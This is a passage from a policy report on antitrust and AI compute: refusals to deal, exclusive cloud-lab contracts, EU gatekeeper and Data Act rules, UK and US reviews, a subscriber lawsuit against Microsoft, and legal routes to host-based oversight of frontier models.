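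Nachbar objects that the doctrine applies too easily to too many things. None of its four elements directly concerns the owner's reason for refusing. If a court examined that reason and found that a monopolist had acted to harm competition, ordinary monopolisation law would already cover the case. The doctrine makes a difference only when the plaintiff can't explain what was anticompetitive about the refusal, and Nachbar thinks this should make courts cautious. He would keep mandatory access as a possible remedy after a court has found some other violation. He also doubts that judges can supervise such access. When US regulators required AT&T to open its network to other services, they spent years defining and managing the connections, and telephone networks changed far more slowly than AI does.

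Nachbar's objection is serious for oversight, because a host that cuts off a lab for safety reasons needs a court that will consider those reasons. Guggenberger's answer is that a 1991 appeals ruling read all legitimate business justifications into the fourth element. But a court would then have to examine motives, which removes much of the simplicity that makes the doctrine attractive.

Hovenkamp thinks both sides are wrong to treat all refusals alike. He imagines a company that builds expensive satellites to sell internet access. In a primary refusal, as he calls it, the company won't let rivals use the satellites to sell internet access too. Forcing it to share would undermine the reward for building the satellites, so he would usually allow the refusal. In a secondary refusal, the company also sells internet telephone calls and blocks other companies' calling services from its network.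 It is using its satellite monopoly to take over a second market, and a court could stop that without ending the original monopoly. Hovenkamp would treat secondary refusals like tying, where a seller makes customers take a second product to get the one they want. The plaintiff would have to show that the refusal closed off an appreciable part of the second market.

Hovenkamp's distinction between primary and secondary refusals works well for AI. If Amazon refused to sell Trainium chips to a rival cloud, that would be a primary refusal. If it refused to rent chips to a lab because the lab's models competed with Amazon's own, that would be a secondary one. Anthropic's refusal to let a rival lab use Claude to improve its models looks mostly primary, while cutting off a coding app that competes with Claude Code looks secondary. Under Hovenkamp's proposal, the app developer would have a stronger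 case than the rival lab, but US courts apply the same nearly impossible standard to all of these refusals.

### Why exclusive dealing fits better

An essential facilities claim is about an owner's refusal to share a facility. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI raised a different problem, because Microsoft was supplying OpenAI and the two had agreed that no other company could. Rival cloud providers lost a very large customer, and until April 2026 they couldn't offer OpenAI's models through an API. Exclusive dealing law covers such agreements, and in the US it can apply even when neither party is a monopolist.

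US courts judge an exclusive deal mainly by how much of the market it closes to rivals, which lawyers call foreclosure. In *Tampa Electric* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a power company's 20-year contract to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier, because the contract covered less than 1 percent of the relevant market. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the appeals court wrote that a violation usually requires foreclosure of roughly 40 or 50 percent, though less may be enough when the seller is a monopolist.

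The result can depend heavily on how the court defines the market. Suppose OpenAI's exclusive supply contract had still been in force at the end of 2025 and had covered all the compute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using.

| Market | Share closed to Microsoft's rivals |
|---|---|
| All AI compute | Probably under 14% |
| Compute used by the five largest labs | 28% |
| Compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of theirs | 59% |

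The 14 percent is an upper limit, based on Epoch AI's view that leading labs probably use less than half of all AI compute. Microsoft would argue for the first market definition, since a chip that serves a bank could also serve a lab. A rival cloud would argue for the third, because Google's own lab was never likely to become its customer. The contract would probably be lawful under the first two definitions and at serious risk of being unlawful under the third.

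The European rules depend more on who the seller is. Under the guidelines, the European Commission presumes that exclusive dealing by a dominant company distorts competition, whichever side asked for the exclusivity, and the company has to produce evidence to the contrary. If the company rebuts the presumption, the Commission looks at its market power, the share of the market covered and the length of the contract. Even a small share can be enough if the customers are strategically important to a new competitor, as OpenAI would have been to almost any cloud provider. OpenAI's exclusive supply arrangement lasted about five and a half years, and in an earlier case about the chipmaker Broadcom, the Commission considered one to three years a long time.

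Microsoft could have answered the presumption with a good argument that it wasn't dominant. The three largest clouds together hold 63 percent of the market, so Microsoft, the second largest, can't have more than about 31 percent. That might not settle the matter if the market were defined as AI compute alone. EU law also has separate rules for restrictive agreements between companies that aren't dominant.

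Spending commitments are harder to challenge. The EU treats a commitment as exclusive if it covers all or most of what the customer needs, and its courts have held that 75 percent is enough. Anthropic's largest cloud commitment, to Google, is less than 14 percent of all the compute and infrastructure it has signed for. A commitment to buy a fixed amount, unlike one to buy a fixed percentage, also lets a growing customer buy all its additional compute from rivals.

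Both legal systems let companies defend exclusivity by pointing to its benefits. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that partnerships between clouds and labs most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which the cloud supplies money and machines and the lab develops models. This is plausible for the early years. Microsoft might not have built a supercomputer for OpenAI in 2020 if OpenAI could have moved to Google as soon as the machine was finished. The argument was weaker by 2024, when Microsoft was short of capacity but still held the exclusive right to supply OpenAI. ChatGPT subscribers allege in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that this exclusivity kept prices high.

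Ending an exclusive deal is also simpler than enforcing a duty to share. A court can strike out the exclusivity clause and let the companies negotiate with whomever they like. To enforce a duty to share, it has to decide who gets how many chips, at what price and for how long. Striking out a clause also doesn't oblige anyone to serve a particular customer. When Amazon became free to sell OpenAI's models in April 2026, it could still refuse any buyer it considered dangerous.

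### Could a provider still refuse a dangerous customer?

Most dangerous customers could not invoke a duty to share, because they don't compete with the provider. If Amazon closes the account of a fraud ring, competition between clouds or labs doesn't suffer, and neither US nor EU law gives the ring a claim. Refusing a rival for safety reasons is the difficult case. Suppose a dominant cloud company with its own models stops renting chips to another lab, citing the lab's skipped safety tests. The company may be protecting the public, removing a competitor, or both.

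In the US, the lab would have to prove that continued access was feasible. The cloud company could reply that serving the lab would endanger its other customers, break its published terms or expose it to lawsuits. The company would very likely win, because these are recognisable business reasons and courts are very reluctant to impose a duty to deal.

A cloud company that refused to serve a lab on safety grounds could argue that the lab was misusing its machines, but not that the world would be safer with fewer labs. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' association, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to keep shoddy and dangerous work off the market. The Court would not accept that competition itself was the danger. The engineers had also acted together, and courts judge agreements between competitors much more strictly than one company's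 decision. Cloud companies that agreed to blacklist a lab would therefore run a greater legal risk than one that refused it alone, although a joint refusal would be far more effective.

The EU puts the burden of proof on the dominant company. In the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a company may refuse access that would compromise "the security or the integrity of the platform". This exception would cover a customer who tried to break into other customers' accounts or steal a model's weights. It applies less clearly to a customer who uses a model to plan an attack on a hospital, because the platform itself keeps working.

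A provider citing harm to outsiders would have to rely on a broader public-interest defence, which the European Commission accepts for aims such as public health and product safety. The aim must be genuine and objectively defined, which it can be if it comes from legislation, official guidance or an impartial standard. But EU courts have held that it is not a dominant company's role to act on its own initiative against products it considers dangerous. More generally, it isn't responsible for making other companies obey the law.

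Heim and colleagues suggest using hosts as verifiers and enforcers, but European judges are suspicious of a dominant company that gives itself such a role. The cases are not quite the same, since a host that stops misuse of its own machines isn't trying to remove someone else's product from the market. Even so, a dominant host would face much less legal risk if it acted under a legal duty rather than its own policy. The Commission compares the defence to a public ban on selling dangerous substances to certain customers, and a supplier can hardly break the law by obeying such a ban.

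A refusal also has to be proportionate, so the provider loses if a milder measure would have worked. It might have to block one application before closing a whole account, or ask for test results before taking back the chips. Providers often can't be that selective, because they don't know which machines are running which model. A court would have to decide whether that excuses the broader measure or whether the provider should have arranged to get this information.

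### Telling a safety reason from a pretext

Judges can check whether a company's behaviour fits its explanation. An EU court didn't believe the drug maker AstraZeneca's justification because no internal document supported it and the company had acted differently in different countries. A host that really feared a lab's model would presumably have some record of the worry from before its decision. Judge Lin used similar evidence in California when she noticed that the Pentagon had written its risk assessment of Anthropic after announcing the result.

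A refusal also looks suspicious when the company changes its explanation. Google first told Enel that Android Auto supported only media and messaging apps from third parties. Later it cited security and the need to ration its engineers' time. Each reason could have been true, but a company with a serious security concern would normally mention it at the start. Failing to answer a request can also count against a dominant company.

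Consistency may be the most useful test for AI. A court could ask whether the provider applies the same rule to its own models and to customers that don't compete with it. Musk's claim that SpaceX could take back its chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity does badly on this test, because nobody has published what would count as harm or who would decide. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies does fairly well, because it has a clear, published ownership threshold, applies to every kind of business and has cost Anthropic a lot of revenue.

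Lost revenue is ambiguous evidence, though. It suggests that a company is sincere when the customers it turns away don't threaten it, but it can suggest the opposite when the customer is a rival, as it did when the ski company in *Aspen Skiing* refused its competitor's money. The court has to ask whether the refusal would have made sense if the customer had not been a competitor.

EU law also restricts companies that make the rules for a market in which they compete. A ruling about the bodies that govern European football held that they can't have the power to keep competitors out at their own discretion. Their rules must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. If Google or Microsoft supervised the labs on its cloud at a government's request, it would be in much the same position, and published criteria would protect it as well as the labs.

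A wrongly excluded rival may wait a long time for a legal remedy. Enel launched JuicePass in 2018, the Italian authority fined Google in 2021, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. Such delays make it unlikely that a provider with a good safety reason would have to restore access before a court has examined the evidence, but they could also let a provider keep a competitor out for years for a bad reason.

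## What have competition authorities decided about cloud and AI deals?

No competition authority in the EU, the UK or the US has ruled that a frontier lab's exclusive compute deal broke the law. Microsoft and OpenAI gave up their exclusivity in stages while several authorities were still looking into it. Regulators have acted more firmly on the cloud market as a whole. The European Commission has provisionally concluded that AWS and Azure should fall under its strictest rules for large platforms, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2025 that weak competition was harming cloud customers.

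These cases are about prices, choice and the ease of changing supplier. The CMA came closest to addressing who can stop a frontier model, when it considered whether supplying OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft control of the company.

| Authority | Subject | Result | Did safety or shut-off play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AWS and Azure as gatekeepers | Preliminary yes in June 2026, final decision pending | No, though officials worry about depending on foreign clouds |
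| CMA | UK cloud market | Found harm in July 2025 | No |
| CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside its merger powers, March 2025 | Only indirectly, through OpenAI's need for compute |
| CMA | Amazon and Google with Anthropic | Outside its merger powers, autumn 2024 | No |
| FTC | AI partnerships | Staff report in January 2025 | No |
| FTC | Microsoft's cloud, software and AI business | Confidential inquiry | Cybersecurity, but not the safety of AI models |
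| Federal court in California | ChatGPT subscribers against Microsoft | Hearing in April 2026 | Subscribers say Microsoft held back OpenAI's compute |

### Why AWS and Azure may become EU gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on gatekeepers, large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers. These duties normally apply to a service that passes three numerical tests. AWS and Azure do not pass all three, but the European Commission can also designate a service after a market investigation. It opened an investigation into each cloud in November 2025. The table compares the tests with the reasons the Commission gives in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026).

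| What the law requires | The usual numerical test | The Commission's reasons for AWS and Azure |
|---|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of three years, or a market value of €75 billion | Both owners are already gatekeepers for other services, and their clouds appear to have outspent and outgrown competitors |
| An important gateway between businesses and their customers | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Very large customer bases, high switching costs and a wide range of connected products |
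| An entrenched and durable position | Passing the user test three years in a row | Both have led the market for many years |

Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the financial test, so their cloud services probably have too few users to meet the user threshold. A hospital that runs its appointment system on Azure counts as one business customer. Its patients don't count as Azure's end users, because they don't pay for the cloud service, yet they can't book an appointment if Azure fails. A user count designed for social networks and app stores misses much of the public's dependence on a cloud provider, so the Commission had good reason to look beyond it.

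The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) calls the move unusual for a law based on numerical thresholds. But the Commission set a precedent in 2024, when it designated Apple's iPad operating system even though the system had missed a threshold.

AI strengthened the case. The Commission found that AWS's and Azure's AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when businesses chose a cloud provider. It added that AI was increasing demand for cloud services and that the two providers seemed to keep much of the increase.

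The Commission began collecting evidence in November 2025, when Azure was the only cloud that could sell API access to OpenAI's models. By the time it published its view, Amazon could sell access too. A business that wants OpenAI's models and its cloud services from one company no longer has to choose Azure, so this part of the case may be weaker. The arguments about switching costs and long-standing market positions don't depend on OpenAI.

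Both companies object. Foo reported in June that an AWS spokesperson had told Reuters that the EU already regulates the cloud through its Data Act, and that a second layer of rules would make Europe less competitive. The two sets of rules do overlap on switching providers and moving data, but the Data Act doesn't stop a large cloud provider from favouring its own products.

Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini. This objection is fairly weak for ordinary cloud services, where Google is well behind AWS and Azure. It is stronger for AI, because Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else and both OpenAI and Anthropic now rent from it. If the Commission designates only AWS and Azure, Google's cloud business will not be subject to these duties.

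The Commission planned to adopt its final decision in November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). Bloomberg's sources warned that the date might slip, and it did. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect the designation, but the Commission had not confirmed it. Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply, so a December decision would take full effect in June 2027. They could challenge it in the EU's General Court, but that would not automatically suspend their duties.

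### What the gatekeeper duties would change

In Reuters' summary, the duties limit self-preferencing, which means treating one's own products better than a competitor's. They also require interoperability, so that services from different companies work together, and data portability, so that customers can take their data elsewhere. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales, or 20 percent for a repeat offence.

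EU lawmakers wrote many of the duties for other kinds of platform, so their effect on AI depends on the details. The ban on self-preferencing, for example, concerns how a gatekeeper ranks products. It might stop Amazon from listing its own models above Claude in Bedrock's catalogue, but it would not clearly require Amazon to supply chips to Anthropic before supplying its own researchers.

Another DMA duty forbids a gatekeeper from using its business customers' private data to compete with them. That would ease the labs' fear that a host might copy them. Amazon and Microsoft could still examine traffic for signs of misuse, as long as they did not use what they learned to compete.

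The DMA also requires fair terms of access, but only from app stores, search engines and social networks. A cloud gatekeeper could therefore refuse a customer it considered dangerous without breaking that rule, although general competition law would still apply.

No duty in the DMA directly bans an exclusive contract between a cloud provider and an AI lab. The Commission can add to the list of duties, and in November 2025 it opened a third investigation into whether the current ones work for the cloud. It aimed to finish within about 18 months, or around May 2027. The Dutch competition authority is helping with all three investigations.

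The Commission's reasons do not include AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that fair cloud markets would secure Europe's "tech sovereignty", and Euronews put that aim in the headline of *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026). The aim overlaps with the worry that an American company might cut off a European hospital or ministry. Gatekeeper duties would make it easier for the hospital to leave its provider in advance, but they would not prevent a sudden shut-off that the US government had ordered.

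### The Data Act's rules on leaving a cloud

The Data Act covers cloud providers of almost every size, including Google. Its rules on switching arrive in stages.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2024 | Providers can charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs them |
| 12 September 2025 | Customers gain a right to switch, with at most two months' notice and normally a 30-day transition |
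| 12 January 2027 | Providers can no longer charge for switching, including for moving data out |

A customer can therefore expect to leave within about three months. If a provider can show that a 30-day transition is technically unfeasible, it can extend the transition to up to seven months. The provider must keep the service running during the transition and help the customer get broadly comparable results from basic computing services at the new provider.

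The Act will help a company with a modest cloud budget more than it helps a frontier lab, because it does not cancel minimum payments or forbid penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Several of these rules, including the ban on switching charges, also do not apply to services that a provider has built mainly for one customer and does not offer in its general catalogue. A cluster of several hundred thousand chips designed around one lab's needs could well be exempt.

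Customers who use a lab's models through a cloud provider can take their own data, such as stored prompts and files, when they leave, but not the model. The Act protects trade secrets and intellectual property, so a company that leaves Bedrock can't demand a copy of Claude's weights. Data portability alone therefore doesn't make frontier models more widely available.

### What the UK found in the cloud market

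The CMA published its decision on the UK cloud market on 31 July 2025, almost two years after Ofcom, the communications regulator, asked it to investigate. AWS and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of what UK customers spent on rented computing infrastructure. Google was third, with 5 to 10 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year.

The CMA blamed part of this on transfer fees and technical differences between the clouds. It also found that Microsoft's software licences harmed competition, because customers get worse terms for running products such as Windows Server on AWS or Google Cloud than on Azure.

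It did not object to committed spending agreements, in which a customer promises to spend a set amount in return for a discount. That finding concerned ordinary business customers, who can often meet their commitments and still use a second cloud. It is limited evidence about a frontier lab's far larger commitments, or about commitments made alongside an investment.

The panel that ran the investigation did not impose any remedies. It recommended that the CMA investigate whether AWS and Microsoft have strategic market status, the UK counterpart to gatekeeper status under the DMA. The CMA writes specific rules for each company with that status, whereas the DMA applies a fixed list. The panel did not propose a rule on how much notice a cloud provider must give before it suspends a large customer, but in principle the CMA could write one, as long as the rule served fair dealing, open choices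 or trust and transparency.

In March 2026 the CMA announced that it would investigate Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and Copilot, starting in May. It held off on investigating cloud services after Amazon and Microsoft offered to change their transfer fees and interoperability. The law allows nine months for such an investigation, so the one into Microsoft's software should end in early 2027. An order to keep Copilot from crowding out other companies' assistants could affect which AI models office workers use, but it would not affect who runs those models.

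### Influence and control in the partnership reviews

The CMA also asked whether the partnerships between clouds and labs amounted to mergers. UK law recognises three levels of power over another company. The lowest is material influence, which is the ability to affect the other company's policy, for example through a board seat or an important supply contract. The next is de facto control, which means effectively deciding that policy, even without a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means owning more than half of the voting shares. Moving up a level can count as a new merger, which the CMA may then review.

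The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) started looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after Microsoft helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not gained de facto control since then. The deadline for reviewing the 2019 change had long passed, so the CMA had no power to take the case further.

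Compute was one of the main reasons for doubt about whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. A company that supplies everything a lab needs to train and run its models might be able to direct the lab's plans without owning it. In January 2025, during the CMA's review, Microsoft let OpenAI use other companies' data centres, and the CMA cited this reduced dependence when it found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Nobody knows what it would have decided if Microsoft had kept its exclusive supply contract. Joel Bamford, who was in charge of mergers at the CMA, stressed that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

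The two Anthropic cases ended sooner. In September 2024 the CMA found that Amazon's partnership fell outside its powers because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25 percent of any relevant market, so it didn't have to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. Two months later it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, and Anthropic was free to buy compute from other companies and sell through them.

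Other authorities reached similar results. Germany's competition office decided in 2023 that it could not review Microsoft's investment because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained its influence. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, but she announced further questions about whether the exclusivity clauses harmed competitors. Seven months later the companies dropped the most restrictive of those clauses.

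Merger law is a poor guide to who can shut off a model. The CMA asked whether Microsoft could direct OpenAI's business over the long term, whereas a host needs only an hour's access to the machines to stop a service. SpaceX, for example, has no known say in how Anthropic is run, but it can disconnect Colossus 1. A company found to have "no control" can therefore still have a great deal of power over a running model. Conversely, an investor with a board seat but no data centres can have considerable influence over a company without being able to shut off its models.

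### What the FTC did after its partnership study

Two of the FTC's five commissioners disagreed with parts of the staff report on AI partnerships when the agency published it in January 2025. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing what staff had learned about the contracts but objected to the report's discussion of harms the partnerships might cause, because he thought the evidence was too thin. Ferguson also warned against rushing to regulate AI and against letting large technology companies use their hold over AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

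The statement mattered because President Trump made Ferguson chairman three days after the report came out. Under him, the FTC was unlikely to challenge a partnership just because it might someday cause harm, but it was still interested in the companies.

The FTC opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024, covering its cloud business, software licences, cybersecurity products and AI. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the FTC had sent demands for information to several of Microsoft's competitors. The FTC was asking whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on other clouds, which is close to what the CMA had found in the UK, and how Microsoft bundles AI and security features with its other software.

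The inquiry is confidential and may end without charges. Its cybersecurity questions concern how Microsoft sells products that many government agencies rely on. Those questions could lead the agency to consider the danger of depending on one supplier, which is a separate issue from whether the supplier should be able to stop an AI model.

### ChatGPT subscribers against Microsoft

Customers brought the only known lawsuit that directly challenges an exclusive compute deal. On 13 October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California on behalf of everyone who had bought a subscription. *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed by the law firm Bathaee Dunne, alleges that Microsoft used its exclusive contract to starve OpenAI of computing power while preparing its own assistant, Copilot. According to the complaint, OpenAI could then serve fewer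 requests, which slowed ChatGPT and delayed new features.

The subscribers say that in June 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute from Google, and OpenAI immediately released better products and cut the price of its tokens (the short pieces of text by which labs bill API customers) by 80 percent. They call this a natural experiment. They also allege that in early 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek started a price war, OpenAI charged 136 to 200 times as much per token as its competitors.

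The experiment is weaker than it looks. The subscribers paid a flat monthly fee rather than buying tokens, and by their own account the fee was about $20 in both February 2023 and October 2025. Their loss would have to be in the quality of the service, which is much harder to measure. The 80 percent price cut applied to one model, o3, and OpenAI attributed it at the time to more efficient software for running the model. DeepSeek's low prices had also put pressure on OpenAI for months.

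A shortage of compute also does not prove that Microsoft deliberately created it, since Microsoft was itself short of AI capacity in 2024. A customer could not easily tell whether a host has too few chips or is deliberately holding them back. Internal documents could show which was the case, for example if they recorded whether Microsoft turned down OpenAI's requests while it had spare machines.

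The subscribers want treble damages, which under US law are three times the proven loss. Someone who paid $20 a month for the two years to February 2025 spent $480. If the court decided that a quarter of that was an overcharge, the loss would be $120 and the award $360. The subscribers also want a court order that could include "the divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

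The complaint warned that Microsoft could still restrict OpenAI's purchases, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal later that month, so part of the request for an order is out of date. The claim for past losses doesn't depend on what the contract allows today.

Microsoft asked the court in December 2025 to dismiss the case, arguing that the subscribers' theory was "fact-free" and made no economic sense (MLex, *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims*, 2025). Microsoft had an obvious reason not to cripple OpenAI, since it owned a large part of the company and took a share of its revenue. The subscribers would answer that Microsoft could gain more by building up Copilot, but they need evidence that Microsoft believed this.

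TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'* describes Microsoft's other defences. Microsoft argues that any injury to ChatGPT subscribers was indirect, because they bought from OpenAI, which alone sets the prices. Microsoft also argues that the contract covered cloud infrastructure, while the alleged harm was to people buying AI assistants.

The two sides also disagree about what kind of agreement this was. US courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as a pact to limit output, without asking whether they caused harm in the particular case. They judge agreements between a supplier and its customer by their effects, which takes far more evidence. The subscribers stress that Copilot competes with ChatGPT, while Microsoft's lawyers stress that Azure was supplying OpenAI. Both descriptions are accurate, but the clause at issue concerned supply, and courts usually judge such clauses by their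 effects.

If the case is not dismissed, Microsoft wants a private arbitrator to hear it, citing the terms users accept when they sign up for ChatGPT. The subscribers say they never agreed to arbitrate with Microsoft. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts questioned why OpenAI's terms should govern claims against another company, but he did not indicate how he would rule on dismissal or arbitration (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*).

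The complaint is about consumers' money, but it bears on oversight more than any of the regulators' cases do. If the allegation is true, an exclusive host slowed down the leading lab for more than two years without the public or the lab's customers knowing. People who want hosts to be able to restrain labs would have an example of a host doing so, but Microsoft would have done it to help Copilot, not because anyone thought ChatGPT was dangerous. If the case reaches document discovery, it could produce the first detailed public evidence of how a host used exclusive power over a frontier lab.

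### How the remedies would affect oversight

European and British officials mostly want to make it easier for customers to switch providers in a concentrated cloud market. They are not trying to break up the large providers, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google would still hold much the same positions if a regulator wanted to supervise frontier AI through the companies that host it.

| Remedy | Likely effect on oversight |
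|---|---|
| No charges for moving data | Hardly any for labs; an excluded business customer can leave more cheaply |
| Services that work together | Weaker restrictions on bad customers, but better protection against a wrongful shut-off |
| Fair ranking of competing products | None |
| No use of customers' data to compete with them | Slightly stronger, because labs have less reason to hide their work |
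| An end to exclusive supply | Harder for one host to stop a lab, and records spread over more hosts |

Easier switching has the most obvious drawback, because it can weaken account bans, which work partly because moving to another cloud is hard. If Amazon bans a customer for using Claude for fraud, and the customer's software works unchanged on Google Cloud, the ban may delay the customer by only an afternoon. But fraudsters usually have little to move. The customers who find switching hard are mainly those with years of data and software on one cloud, such as banks and hospitals, and very few of them are trying to misuse a model. The remedies therefore give much more freedom to legitimate customers than to criminals.

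The same freedom limits the damage when a shut-off is a mistake or an abuse of power. Common technical standards might have shortened the Pentagon's seven-month move away from Claude, though the Pentagon would still have had to test the new models.

A court would probably not read the Data Act's right to switch as letting a customer suspended for misuse keep its service and continue the misuse for a few more months. The old provider has to maintain the service during the transition, but that duty covers services under the contract, and most cloud contracts let the provider suspend a customer for misuse.

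A departing customer can also require its old provider to erase its data, including data that investigators might want. This probably causes little loss of evidence, because Amazon and Google keep the logs they use to detect misuse of frontier models for no more than 30 days anyway. An authority investigating a crime can order a provider to preserve records for longer.

Interoperability could even help a regulator monitor AI. If clouds described computing jobs and security alerts in a common format, the regulator could more easily add up the computing in a training run that a lab had split between two hosts. But the European and British cases concern formats that help customers move between clouds, and a standard for moving files doesn't record how many operations a chip performed or why a filter blocked a prompt.

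If a competition duty under the DMA conflicts with safety, a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to exempt it from that duty on grounds of public health or public security. Amazon, for example, could request an exemption if a duty to share traffic data with business users would reveal how its filters detect attempts to build a weapon. It would have to explain the danger to the Commission, so an official outside the company would review the safety claim before the exemption took effect.

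## Could governments get the same oversight without exclusive deals?

Governments could get most of the same oversight by placing legal duties on every host and lab, whatever contracts they have signed. They would lose some speed, because an order to stop a model would have to reach several companies instead of one. Few of these duties exist so far. The EU can require a lab to withdraw a model, while the US has mainly proposals, voluntary commitments and an unfinished bill at the federal level.

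| Route | What authorities could see | What they could restrict or stop | Does it work with many hosts? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on every host | Who rents a lot of compute, and for what declared purpose | A customer's access to chips | Yes, if someone adds up the records | Paperwork, less privacy, and customers who move abroad |
| Duties on the lab | Risk assessments, test results and incidents | A model's sale, and perhaps its training and internal use | Yes, but hosts must carry out part of an order | Compliance costs that large labs can bear more easily |
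| Assessors inside the lab | Training, internal use and safety practices | Nothing directly | Yes | Exposure of trade secrets |
| The cloud as a utility | Hosts' terms, prices and reliability | Unfair treatment by a host, but not a model | Yes | Possibly less investment, and more disputes over refusals |

### Duties on every host

Banks have to verify who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for companies that rent out AI compute, which would apply above a threshold of total computation. These companies would have to report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government, and the government could tell them to refuse a customer.

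Egan and Heim think governments can control rented chips more precisely than exported ones. The US can't take back a chip after allowing its export to China, but a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time. They therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds. They thought a ban would take business from US companies and push Chinese labs towards other suppliers.

The scheme would work with any number of hosts, but a lab could stay below the threshold at each one by splitting a training run among them. Egan and Heim wanted hosts to work with each other and with the government to prevent this. Their proposal also excluded the compute used to run finished models. Someone who uses a few dollars' worth of a model to plan a crime would never come near the threshold.

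Congress has not adopted the scheme. Ramzanali (2025) was still urging Congress to pass know-your-customer rules two years later in *How to Regulate the Cloud*.

The Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the department restrict particular foreign customers. But it would not have covered OpenAI's training on Azure, because OpenAI is American. The reporting duty rested partly on the 2023 executive order that the government revoked in January 2025, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

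California's legislature went further in August 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to check a customer's identity and business purpose, and assess whether the customer planned to train a model covered by the bill, before the customer could use enough compute to train one. The bill would also have gone beyond record-keeping by requiring operators to be able, before anything went wrong, to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

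The bill defined a cluster partly by its speed, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 chips at the speed used in the earlier training example. The 40,000 chips in that example could pass 10^26 operations in 90 days, yet their operator would have had no duties under this part of the bill. Faster chips would have brought much smaller clusters over the threshold, so a fixed threshold needs regular revision.

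Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. California's later AI safety law, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers and has no equivalent rules for cluster operators.

### Chips rented from abroad

US export controls can stop a company from shipping an advanced chip to China. But the bureau that enforces them has no authority to require a licence when a foreign customer uses the same chip over the internet, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting the government extend export controls to remote use of an item if that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

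The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and the labs' recent appeals for regulation have produced no new laws. The Senate is considering its own text. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that this text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly, which could leave some ways of renting compute outside the controls.

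The bill would work with any number of hosts because the control applies to the chip itself. A licence requirement would give officials information about foreign customers and a way to refuse them, but it would do little to help officials supervise an American lab that trains its models on American machines.

Its main cost would fall on cloud companies. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), they have built their compliance systems on the nearly twenty-year-old understanding that providing computing power is not an export. They would have to redesign those systems, and some foreign customers would probably choose a host outside American control rather than wait for a licence.

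### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the lab, which is easier to find than every machine running its models. The Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an API or with access to the source code. If necessary, the Commission can require the lab to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a lab that disobeys up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

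The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026 and doesn't appear to have ordered a withdrawal yet. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the lab, and the Commission can accept binding commitments instead of ordering a withdrawal. This gives the lab a chance to correct a mistaken accusation, but it could be slow in an emergency.

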